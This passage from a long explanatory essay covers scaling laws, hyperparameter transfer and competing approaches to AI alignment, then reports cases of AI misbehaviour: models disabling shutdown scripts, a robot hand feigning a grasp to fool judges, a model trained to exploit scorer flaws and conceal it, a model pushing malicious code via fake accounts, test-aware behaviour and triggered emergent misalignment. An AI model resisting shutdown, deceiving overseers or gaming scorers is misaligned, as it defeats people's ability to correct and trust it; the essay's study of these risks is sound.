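| Loss from limited data | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| Total | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |

The difference looks tiny because most of the loss is the part that no training can remove. The remaining loss is 14% lower for Chinchilla than for Gopher. By the same formula, a model with the right proportions could have matched Gopher with about half of Gopher's compute. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. This was a success for extrapolation, because the experiments with fixed budgets had stopped at 3 × 10²¹ operations and Chinchilla used nearly 200 times as many.

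### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the discrepancy came from the schedule for lowering the learning rate during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used a schedule designed for very long runs, even when they measured the loss much earlier. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation and several others in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 method, changed one thing at a time over more than 900 training runs, and recalculated the exponent that describes how fast the best model size grows with compute.

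| Method | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| The 2020 method | 0.835 |
| Count the last layer's computation | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.602 |
| Also match the learning rate schedule to the run | 0.571 |
| Tune other hyperparameters for each model size instead | 0.497 |

(Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.88 and lowered it to 0.73 with a correction for the size of their mini-batches.)

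The last layer of a language model calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary, and leaving this out understates the computation by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. The 2020 study used the same warmup for every model, raising the learning rate gradually over the first 3,000 steps. The small models should have finished training by then, so they seemed to need more data than they did. Their mini-batches of half a million tokens also left them only a few hundred training steps. The learning-rate decay schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues blamed made little difference.

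Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy to the uncounted vocabulary parameters. They took the Chinchilla formula, counted parameters as the 2020 study did, and calculated the best model size over the range that study covered. The result looks like a power law over that range, with an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78, although it isn't one. They then trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the vocabulary parameters.

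The two explanations overlap, since both involve the part of the network that handles the vocabulary. Porian and colleagues have stronger evidence about the remaining causes because they changed the training itself. Either way, Kaplan and colleagues chose a way of counting that made their lines cleaner, which contributed to the wrong advice.

### Where a fitted law stops working

Kaplan and colleagues knew that their laws had to fail somewhere, because their formula predicts that the loss will fall towards zero, which is impossible for real text. They also noticed that two of the laws contradict each other. If developers follow the 2020 advice, they add data so slowly that the law for data limits the fall in loss to C^−0.03, while the law for compute predicts C^−0.05. The two predictions cross at about 10²⁴ operations, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of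 ten. Kaplan and colleagues thought that this point was many orders of magnitude away, but two years later Chinchilla's training took almost 6 × 10²³ operations.

The advice on model size went wrong with much less computation than that. In a direct comparison at 10²¹ operations, the size Hoffmann and colleagues recommended did better. The contradiction between the laws was a useful warning about very large models, but it could not reveal an error in how the researchers had trained the small ones.

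Even the corrected law was fitted badly. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data from the colours of dots in one of the 2022 paper's figures and found that the published formula did not match them. The formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. The fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made them so small that it stopped too early. The 2022 paper also gave an uncertainty range so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The new fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the 2022 paper's other two methods. Developers who used Chinchilla's proportions were therefore safe, but anyone who relied on the published formula would have trained models that were too small.

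The optimum also depends on what a developer is trying to minimise. About 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that budget excludes the compute needed to run the model afterwards. By the corrected formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla could reach the same loss with 2.6 times as much data. Training it would take about 30% more compute, but each later use would take half as much, so the smaller model needs less compute overall if it has many users.

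Scaling laws predict loss, which is only loosely connected to particular skills. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics, and no better in two others. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that a smooth fall in loss could hide abrupt changes in what a model can do.

A derivation would help with some of these problems by showing what the exponents depend on. In the 1850s Thomson could tell the Atlantic company to change its cable's copper and insulation because his theory included both. Scaling laws do not yet have a comparable theory for their exponents. Many researchers suspect that the exponents come from power laws in the data, such as Zipf's law for the frequency of words. But *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports power laws even for networks trained on random walks on graphs, where the data contain none. *Deriving Neural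 Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) goes further than most work by connecting the fall in a model's errors to two properties of natural language. Simon and colleagues count this as progress but say that nobody can yet reliably predict the exponents for realistic networks.

### Why the best learning rate depends on width

The best learning rate for a narrow network is usually too high for a wide one because of how each unit adds up its inputs. Suppose a unit has n inputs, each either +1 or −1, and multiplies each by a weight. The initial weights are random, so the products partly cancel and their sum grows only as √n. Developers compensate by making the initial weights about 1/√n in size, which keeps the size of the unit's output near 1 at any width.

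The changes during training reinforce each other instead of cancelling. If a higher output would lower the loss, the optimizer Adam moves each weight by about η in the direction that raises the output, so the n changes add up to about nη.

| Width n | Typical output at the start | Change after one step with η = 0.001 | η under μP | Change under μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.001 | 0.26 |
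| 4,096 | 1 | 4.1 | 0.0000625 | 0.26 |

With the same learning rate, one step changes the narrow network's output by a quarter of its size and the wide network's by four times its size. Under μP, developers make the learning rate for such a layer proportional to 1/n. The second network is 16 times as wide, so its learning rate is 16 times smaller and the change is the same as before. The general rule is

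η = η₀ × width^c

where developers tune η₀ on a small network and the theory provides c. For layers between hidden units c is −1 with Adam, and for the layer that reads the input it is 0, because the number of inputs stays the same.

The final layer needs separate treatment. Its weights usually start at a size of 1/√n, where n is the network's width. At that size, tiny changes in thousands of units are together enough to correct the network's answer. As the width goes to infinity, the units inside the network hardly change, so it never learns new internal features. Theorists call this *lazy* training. In μP the final layer's weights start smaller, at 1/n, so the units have to change more to affect the answer.

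Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment that shows the difference in a small network. They trained a network of 200 units to imitate one with three. When they multiplied its output by 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the weight directions of the three units. With a multiplier of 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell.

Greg Yang and Edward Hu proved that every way of scaling the hyperparameters with width either fails (training blows up or nothing changes) or leads to one of two limits, lazy or feature learning. Fitting a curve to experiments could not have ruled out a third limit.

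### What μP saves, and why it works at real widths

In 2022 Yang and other colleagues used μP to choose settings for large models by tuning small ones. With settings from a 13-million-parameter model, they beat the published results for BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters. All the tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. With settings from a 40-million-parameter model, they beat the published results for a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the training. They also trained transformers of many widths with different learning rates. Under the usual scaling the best learning rate fell as the width increased, and under μP it stayed almost the same.

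In an interview with Imbue, the AI company where he is a research fellow, Simon compared the method to testing a scale model of a bridge before building the real one. Engineers can learn from the scale model only if they know how stress and strength change with size. He said developers used μP a lot "around the GPT-4, GPT-5 era" and that many forms of it are now part of how people think about scaling. Companies rarely publish their training methods, so it is hard to check how many still use μP in its original form.

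The theory is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and real networks are far from that limit, with widths in the thousands and training sets of trillions of tokens. The theory implies that the best learning rate stabilizes as width increases, but it doesn't predict how soon. If this happened only at a width of a million, μP would save no compute. Simon and colleagues cite three papers from 2024 and 2025 that begin to explain μP's success. According to these papers, a few statistics of the network largely determine the best hyperparameters, and under μP these statistics stop changing at quite small widths.

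Many theorists make a broader assumption, that a real network is a rough approximation to an infinite one, much as a weather model approximates the continuous atmosphere with a grid. Simon and colleagues call this the *Discretization Hypothesis* and say that it would be refuted if finite size had a benefit that developers could not get in any other way. Depth is less settled than width. Theorists can multiply each layer's contribution by 1/depth or by 1/√depth, and the two choices lead real transformers to different solutions.

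Developers can also transfer hyperparameters without a derivation. Porian and colleagues found the best learning rates and batch sizes for models with 5 to 108 million parameters, fitted power laws to them, and used the power laws to choose values for models of up to 901 million. At first they got poor results with small batches because they kept Adam's β₂ at 0.95. Raising it to 0.99 or 0.999 fixed the problem, as Yushun Zhang and colleagues' theory of Adam would suggest. A fitted rule can account for things that μP leaves out, such as the effect of the data, but developers have to repeat the experiments when they change the network or the optimizer. With μP they can work out which exponents should change, at least for width.

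### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues published their case for a full theory in April 2026. They call the theory *learning mechanics* because training moves a network through the space of possible weights much as forces move an object through physical space. The gradient acts as the force, and training tends to settle at a local minimum of the loss. They give five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging, each with a parallel in physics.

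| Evidence | Example in deep learning | Parallel in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cases that theorists can solve exactly | Networks whose layers only multiply and add | The hydrogen atom |
| Limits that simplify the mathematics | Infinitely wide layers | A gas with infinitely many molecules |
| Simple empirical laws | Scaling laws | Kepler's laws |
| Hyperparameters that theorists can separate | μP | The Reynolds number, which predicts when flow becomes turbulent |
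| Behaviour that different systems share | Similar features in different networks | Critical points in fluids and magnets |

The smallest example of a solvable network has two weights, one after the other, and multiplies its input by a = w₁w₂. Suppose that the right multiple is s. If the weights start out equal and the learning rate is very small, a changes at the rate

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

This is the equation for a population that grows quickly until it reaches a ceiling. If a starts at 0.001, it takes 1.3 units of time to get halfway when s is 3, but 3.5 units when s is 1. A larger network of this kind can contain many such pairs, so it learns the strongest pattern in its data first and the weaker ones later, in steps. Similarly, ordinary networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones. But ordinary networks also contain nonlinear functions, and theorists have solved such networks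 only in special cases.

The evidence for shared behaviour is striking but harder to interpret. Image generators with different designs produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. The internal representations of language models become more like those of vision models as the language models improve. However, Simon and colleagues cite 2026 work that found this convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. The parallel with critical points is also incomplete. Wilson's renormalization group let physicists calculate exponents that many materials share, while the exponents of scaling laws vary with the data and nobody can calculate them reliably.

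Simon and colleagues acknowledge that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". They expect theorists to solve ten open problems over the next decade, including how to predict scaling-law exponents and whether developers could do without hyperparameters. These problems are useful tests because failure to solve them would be easy to recognise.

### Objections to the project

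Some sceptics say that if a theory existed, researchers would have found it after decades of trying. Simon and colleagues reply that large networks are recent, that physicists and others have joined the field, and that most major sciences took decades to develop. Their reply answers the sceptics' argument but does not show that a theory exists.

Another objection is that theorists understand only toy networks, which have little in common with a large language model. Josh Albrecht, Imbue's co-founder and a former machine learning researcher, told Simon in the interview that many practitioners had come to see theory as "kind of useless or pointless". Simon and colleagues respond that a theory of one small part can be useful without a theory of the whole, citing scaling laws, μP and theoretically motivated optimizers.

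Only μP fully supports this answer. Researchers found the scaling laws by measurement and still can't derive them. Simon and colleagues also cite the optimizer Muon, which developers adopted without a proof. In the interview, Simon defined theory more broadly, counting the measurement of how one hyperparameter scales with another as an early form of it. He said that large companies have whole teams for this, and that theorists can often explain an exponent once someone has measured it clearly. By that definition theory is already very useful, but mostly because it includes careful experiment, which is close to what Rahimi and Recht asked for in 2017.

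Others doubt that training dynamics are the right subject, because people mostly care about what a model does, and that may depend more on its data than on how gradient descent works. Simon and colleagues agree that the field also needs a theory of data. They accept, too, that their theory would describe models at a much lower level than questions about goals or personality do, with interpretability in between. These concessions make their claim more plausible, but they also mean that a complete learning mechanics would leave many of the questions that worry the public unanswered.

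### When AI does the research

The newest objection is that AI will understand itself before people do, so people have little reason to build a theory themselves. Simon and colleagues thought it unlikely that AI working alone would suddenly solve deep learning theory, and expected human experts to remain involved. Events in mathematics have since made their prediction less certain. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners declared that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that the declaration came a week after AI had solved one of the biggest of these problems.

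The medallists objected to how AI companies were using this ability. In the statement, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy for achieving the primary goal of conceptual understanding". Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because it required new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. The medallists say companies often rush to announce AI solutions before anyone has written them up properly or isolated the new methods. They fear that a flood of "true/false" answers could leave mathematicians with less understanding than before. They also say AI could speed up real understanding, depending on how people use it.

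Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks these objections will become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding keeps changing. For example, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in the same way. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks one person must be able to follow the whole argument, but it doesn't answer the complaint about haste, because mathematicians worked on the classification for decades and taught each other its methods as they did.

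The medallists' distinction applies less directly to machine learning, where a working method is often the goal rather than a proxy for something else. A developer who wants the right learning rate will be satisfied with the number. The question for developers is therefore whether AI makes understanding easier to gain, or makes experiments so easy to run that developers no longer need to understand why a method works.

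For small experiments, AI should mainly reduce the effort needed to gain understanding. The disagreement between the 2020 and 2022 scaling laws lasted two years, although Porian and colleagues settled most of it with models of under a billion parameters. Their work took patience more than computing power, since someone had to suspect the warmup, change it and repeat the runs. AI agents could run many such tests at once. They could also check the fits, and might have caught the error that Besiroglu and colleagues found by reading colours from a graph.

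An AI doing research needs as much hardware for a full-size training run as a human researcher does. When each run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, both have to predict the result from smaller runs, using either a fitted law or a derived rule. AI may well find better laws and rules, but it will still need them. Proofs would help with only part of this. An AI could prove a new theorem about infinitely wide networks, but someone would still have to measure experimentally how closely a network with a width of 4,096 approximates that limit.

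AI could also find rules that work without explaining them in a way people can follow. Such rules would be enough for choosing a learning rate, because a developer can check the choice by training the model. Simon and colleagues' last answer to the objection concerns safety, where such checks are harder. They argue that people will have to oversee AI systems unless they trust the systems to police themselves, and that a theory people can read would give them a starting point for that oversight.

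## Can an AI system be relied on without being understood?

A single training run is enough to confirm a choice of learning rate, but not to confirm that a system will be safe. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when nobody is checking. Some alignment researchers think they must first work out, at least in theory, what a reliable AI system would be, while others think they can start from existing systems and improve them.

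### The case for understanding first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, argued for theoretical foundations. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky explained why in "The Rocket Alignment Problem" (2018), a dialogue set in a world that has aeroplanes but neither calculus nor Newton's laws. One character, Alfonso, thinks a pilot can point a rocket at the Moon and correct its course on the way. Beth, a mathematician, replies that nobody can yet describe a path from the Earth to the Moon, even for an imaginary rocket in a world without air. She suspects the path is curved and that steering fins will stop working high up.

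"The Rocket Alignment Problem" uses a fictional dialogue about rocketry to discuss AI alignment. Beth is trying to work out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will launch rockets from cannons. She agrees, but says that anyone able to plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, so she is alarmed that nobody can solve it. She wants mathematics to make proposals precise enough for other people to find the mistakes in them, though she doesn't expect it to provide certainty. She hopes to improve on "an approximately 0% chance of success".

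The history of the Atlantic telegraph gives this argument some support, since Thomson's theory revealed a limit that experience with short cables had not shown. But Thomson worked with known laws of electricity and had real cables to measure. Readers of the dialogue also know that Beth is right, because they are familiar with Newton's work. Nobody knows whether alignment is missing a similar theory, or whether studying idealised agents would lead to it.

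MIRI's best-known result is *logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A real machine has limited time, so it can be uncertain about a mathematical fact even when it has all the information needed to calculate it. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted rules for assigning sensible probabilities to such facts.

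"Logical Induction" describes a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true and nothing if it is false, and its price serves as the statement's probability. Suppose a statement and its negation both cost 60 cents. These prices are inconsistent, and a trader can gain 20 cents by selling one share of each for $1.20, since exactly $1 will have to be paid out. Traders can also profit from patterns that the prices don't reflect. If about a tenth of the statements "the 10ⁿth digit of π is a 7" (for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on) are true, but the market keeps charging 30 cents for each, a trader who sells shares will gain an average of 20 cents per share.

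A market is a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can set prices that meet this condition. Each day it considers a longer list of trading strategies and finds prices at which they cannot make a combined profit. They derived many other properties from this condition. The prices, read as probabilities, become consistent in the limit, and they settle near 10% for each possible value of a digit of π if no efficient method predicts the digits better. The algorithm also learns to trust its own future probabilities, which matters to anyone who wants an AI system to design a successor it can rely on.

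The theorem solves its intended problem, but the algorithm is far too slow to use. The theorem also describes how an ideal reasoner could handle uncertainty, while developers need to know what a particular trained network will do. It has had no visible effect on how they train or test language models.

### The case for working on existing systems

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in a 2016 essay that developers might reach human-level AI by enlarging the systems they already had, without any new idea about the nature of intelligence. AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?* defines *prosaic* alignment as alignment work based on this assumption. If the assumption holds, researchers can test their proposals on current systems. The work is also urgent, because powerful AI could arrive without a conceptual breakthrough as a warning sign.

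In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how a system could learn a goal that nobody knew how to write down. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which training makes a system's higher-scoring attempts more likely. A person watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one. A second network learned to give each clip a score r such that

probability that a person prefers A to B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

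A clip that scores one point more than another should win 73% of comparisons between them. The robot then trained to raise its score, and it learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. Developers later used this method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, to turn language models into chatbots.

The same project revealed a weakness in the method, which rewards whatever looks good to the person judging. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to move between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The difference between how good the work looks and how good it is can grow as the work gets harder to judge. Christiano and others proposed ways to help the judges, such as having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question.

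### What became of the two programmes

MIRI reported in 2020 that a large research effort it had begun in 2017 had mostly failed. In 2024 it made policy and public communication its priorities, and its leaders saw no new line of alignment research promising enough to pursue themselves. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a book in 2025 that calls for an international halt to developing superintelligence. They still think developers need to understand what they are building, but no longer expect anyone to achieve this in time.

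Christiano's method became standard, but he has not concluded that it is enough. He said in his *AMA*, an online question session, that he left OpenAI in 2021 largely to do more theoretical work. He founded the Alignment Research Center, which tries to estimate how often a network will behave in some rare way by reasoning about its internal calculations instead of waiting for examples. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the centre tested early versions of this approach on small language models, with outputs as rare as one in a billion. Extrapolating from the models' internal activity did better than random sampling, but searching for inputs likely to produce the rare output did better still.

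In September, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he did not think the AI industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. In a November interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will help find a better one. So the researcher most associated with practical alignment now considers the available methods inadequate, while MIRI's alternative did not produce a usable method.

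### Reading a network's internals

A third option is interpretability, in which researchers take a network that works and try to find out how. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued in "The Urgency of Interpretability" (2025) that researchers had little time to do this. He thought AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it unacceptable to know so little about how such systems worked. Without that knowledge, he argued, developers cannot rule out that a model has learned to deceive them, and they cannot set limits on its errors for uses where a single mistake could be very harmful. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

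Single units in a network are hard to interpret because a network can represent more concepts than it has units. Two units can represent three concepts as arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When one concept is active, the reading along its own arrow is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero leaves only the active concept's reading. A network with thousands of units can store far more concepts than units, as long as few are active at once.

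To separate them, researchers train a second network called a *sparse autoencoder*. It rewrites a layer's activity x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a direction called a *feature*, and each f is that feature's strength. Training keeps almost all the strengths at zero for any one input. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most and guess what it represents. In 2024 Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one of its models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held that feature at a high value, the model claimed to be the bridge.

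The features found by sparse autoencoders leave a lot unexplained. OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When researchers replaced the activity in one part of the model with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, the model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability" (2025) that more effort would not fix this. They listed methods that had attracted excitement and then disappointed, such as highlighting the parts of an image that a network supposedly relied on. They also cited researchers at DeepMind who spent months tracing how Chinchilla picks the letter of a multiple-choice answer, and whose explanation only partly held when they changed the letters. Hendrycks and Hiscott compared networks to brains and weather, whose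 large-scale patterns people can study without accounting for every part. They recommended working from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across the whole network. Hendrycks had helped to develop one such method.

Wilson's work on magnets shows that large-scale behaviour can depend very little on small details. But those results concern typical behaviour, and safety often depends on rare cases. Steamboat boilers burst at their weakest plate, however strong the rest of the iron was. Researchers working top-down could miss a small mechanism that is active only on unusual inputs, while those working bottom-up might never get to it.

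Neel Nanda's group at Google DeepMind had been among the main developers of sparse autoencoders. In March 2025 the group reported testing them on a practical task, detecting harmful requests from a model's internal activity. A *linear probe*, which compares a weighted sum of the activity with a threshold, was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request it had not been trained on. A detector that used about 20 autoencoder features fitted the familiar requests but did clearly worse on new kinds. The group cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. In December 2025 it announced that it would stop aiming for complete explanations of networks and would judge its research by progress on measurable tasks, trying the simplest methods first.

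### Two investigations

In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how useful it is to look inside a model. They trained a model to exploit 52 invented flaws in the system that scored its answers. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that the system gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They also trained it not to reveal this. Four teams who did not know the objective then had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model.

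The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only chat with the model, did not. Autoencoder features pointed some auditors towards the scorer's flaws, but searching the training data and provoking the model into revealing its objective also worked. The experiment strongly supports giving auditors access to weights and training data. It supports interpretability less strongly, because the successful teams had several other tools.

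In the second case, simple methods were enough. Palisade Research, a non-profit, told several models that a script would soon shut down their computer, and some of them disabled the script. OpenAI's o3 did so in 7 of 100 runs even when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated similar behaviour in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by reading its written reasoning and changing the instructions. The model appeared to treat the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing its task, and it stopped resisting when they told it that allowing the shutdown took priority. They could rule out the more alarming explanation, an instinct for self-preservation, for this model without using features or probes, though Palisade later found that some other models still resisted under clearer instructions.

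### The argument from medicine

Doctors often rely on treatments that nobody can explain. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but John Vane discovered how it reduces pain and inflammation only in 1971. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades without being sure why it stabilises mood. In "Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions" (2019), the philosopher Alex London used this reliance to argue that people can justify using an opaque system if they have tested its reliability. He added that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a demand for explanations can lead doctors to choose a treatment with a convincing explanation over one that works.

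The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows how dangerous a convincing explanation can be. Patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors expected encainide and flecainide, which suppress those beats, to save lives. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but they also caused deaths. In the results from 1991, 63 of 755 patients who took them had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo (3.5%).

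Opaque systems can also fail in ways that accuracy scores don't reveal. In the 1990s researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network did better than a standard statistical method, but the team rejected it because a simpler, readable model trained on the same data had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern was real in the records, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home could have killed patients with asthma. London replies that researchers should test the decision a system will be used for, not just its accuracy on old records. A trial in which the model chose who went home would have exposed the error, but reading the simpler model exposed it without putting any patient at risk.

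A trial justifies relying on something only if it behaves the same way in later use. An aspirin tablet has the same chemistry in a trial as in a kitchen, but a language model can respond to signs that it is being tested. Statistics can't correct for this. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 30,000 clean tests, that limit is one in 10,000, which could still mean 1,000 failures a day for a system used ten million times a day. The limit also assumes that the test conditions resemble those of actual use. If the system fails only when it sees no signs of a test, it will pass all 30,000 tests regardless of how often it fails in use.

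Relying on AI systems without understanding them is now a practical problem. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the developer into approving it. Newer Claude models behaved better when the institute repeated the scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, a question that does not arise in drug trials.

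Scores can also mislead. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. She adds that researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control.

London's argument is therefore strongest for systems with one job and a measurable outcome, such as those that read X-rays. It is much weaker for general-purpose agents, which do many different tasks and which developers replace every few months. Regulators also monitor approved drugs and can withdraw them if patients come to harm, but that safeguard is no use against a failure that nobody can reverse.

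### A surprise from six thousand pieces of code

In "Emergent Misalignment" (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues reported one of the clearest failures of prediction. They trained GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes without warning the user. The training data contained nothing about ethics or politics. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

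In two controls, a model trained on secure code stayed normal, and so did one trained on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples had asked for it for a security class. The code alone was therefore not the cause, and the model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would write it without warning anyone. In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present. That model gave bad answers about half the time with the phrase and almost never without it, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the problem.

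No theory had predicted this, and researchers the team polled before publication had not expected it. The theories of training that Simon and colleagues hope for would describe networks at too low a level to predict it easily.

Looking inside the models did help afterwards. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared autoencoder features before and after this kind of training. One feature, which they called "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. They then mixed correct and incorrect training data. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% to 75% of the data was incorrect, depending on the subject. But the feature could become more active with as little as 5% incorrect data, when the standard test still found no misaligned answers and anyone relying on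 it would have concluded that the model was unaffected.

The team knew which feature to watch only because they had already seen the failure. They can now look for the same problem in other models, but the next unexpected failure may involve a different feature. Training on a few hundred good examples also restored normal behaviour, so once developers knew about the damage, they could repair it without a full explanation.

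In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) has since argued that alignment science lacks good concepts for describing models. He suggests describing them in terms of "cognitive patterns", computations inside a model that influence its actions and that training can strengthen or weaken. His criticism is close to Beth's complaint in the rocket dialogue, but he wants concepts that match how existing models are trained.

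### METR's review of a safety argument

By 2026 developers were publishing long arguments for the safety of their models. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do much serious harm without someone noticing. It also claims that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not discovered is "very unlikely".

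Anthropic supports the second claim with four kinds of evidence. It says that its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely", while experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of the actual training each make it "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can make a strong case if they would be wrong for different reasons. But if models behaved well only under observation, both the tests and the experience with earlier models would be misleading. Anthropic lists this among the limitations, and says models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

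Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report, so a deeper investigation might have found better or worse evidence.

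A safety argument based on a model's limited capabilities requires little understanding of its aims. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and that a misaligned model would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe from misalignment is then 0.1%. If a later model is just as likely to be misaligned but would then have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk is 5%. The argument fails as models become more capable, and developers then need good evidence about the probability of misalignment, which METR found hardest to establish.

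That margin is shrinking. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more non-public data, again found that catastrophic risk was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that such capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

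### How traits spread during training

Evidence about a model's aims could also come from a theory of how training produces them. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a framework for this, called Trait Selection Decomposition, on 3 December 2026. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes it as a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers want to replace verbal arguments about these pressures with quantities that people who disagree can test.

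A much simpler model than theirs shows what such a pressure is. Suppose a system takes a forbidden shortcut in a share p of its attempts, that attempts with the shortcut score 0.9, and that the others score 0.5. If each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to their score, the share changes by

change in p = p(1 − p)(0.9 − 0.5) / average score

Starting from 10%, the shortcut's share rises to 16.7% after one round, 26.5% after two and 39.3% after three. The same formula applies if developers penalise the shortcut. If a monitor catches half of the shortcuts and scores them zero, the average score with the shortcut falls to 0.45, below 0.5, and the shortcut slowly becomes rarer. If the monitor catches only a third, the average is 0.6 and the shortcut still spreads.

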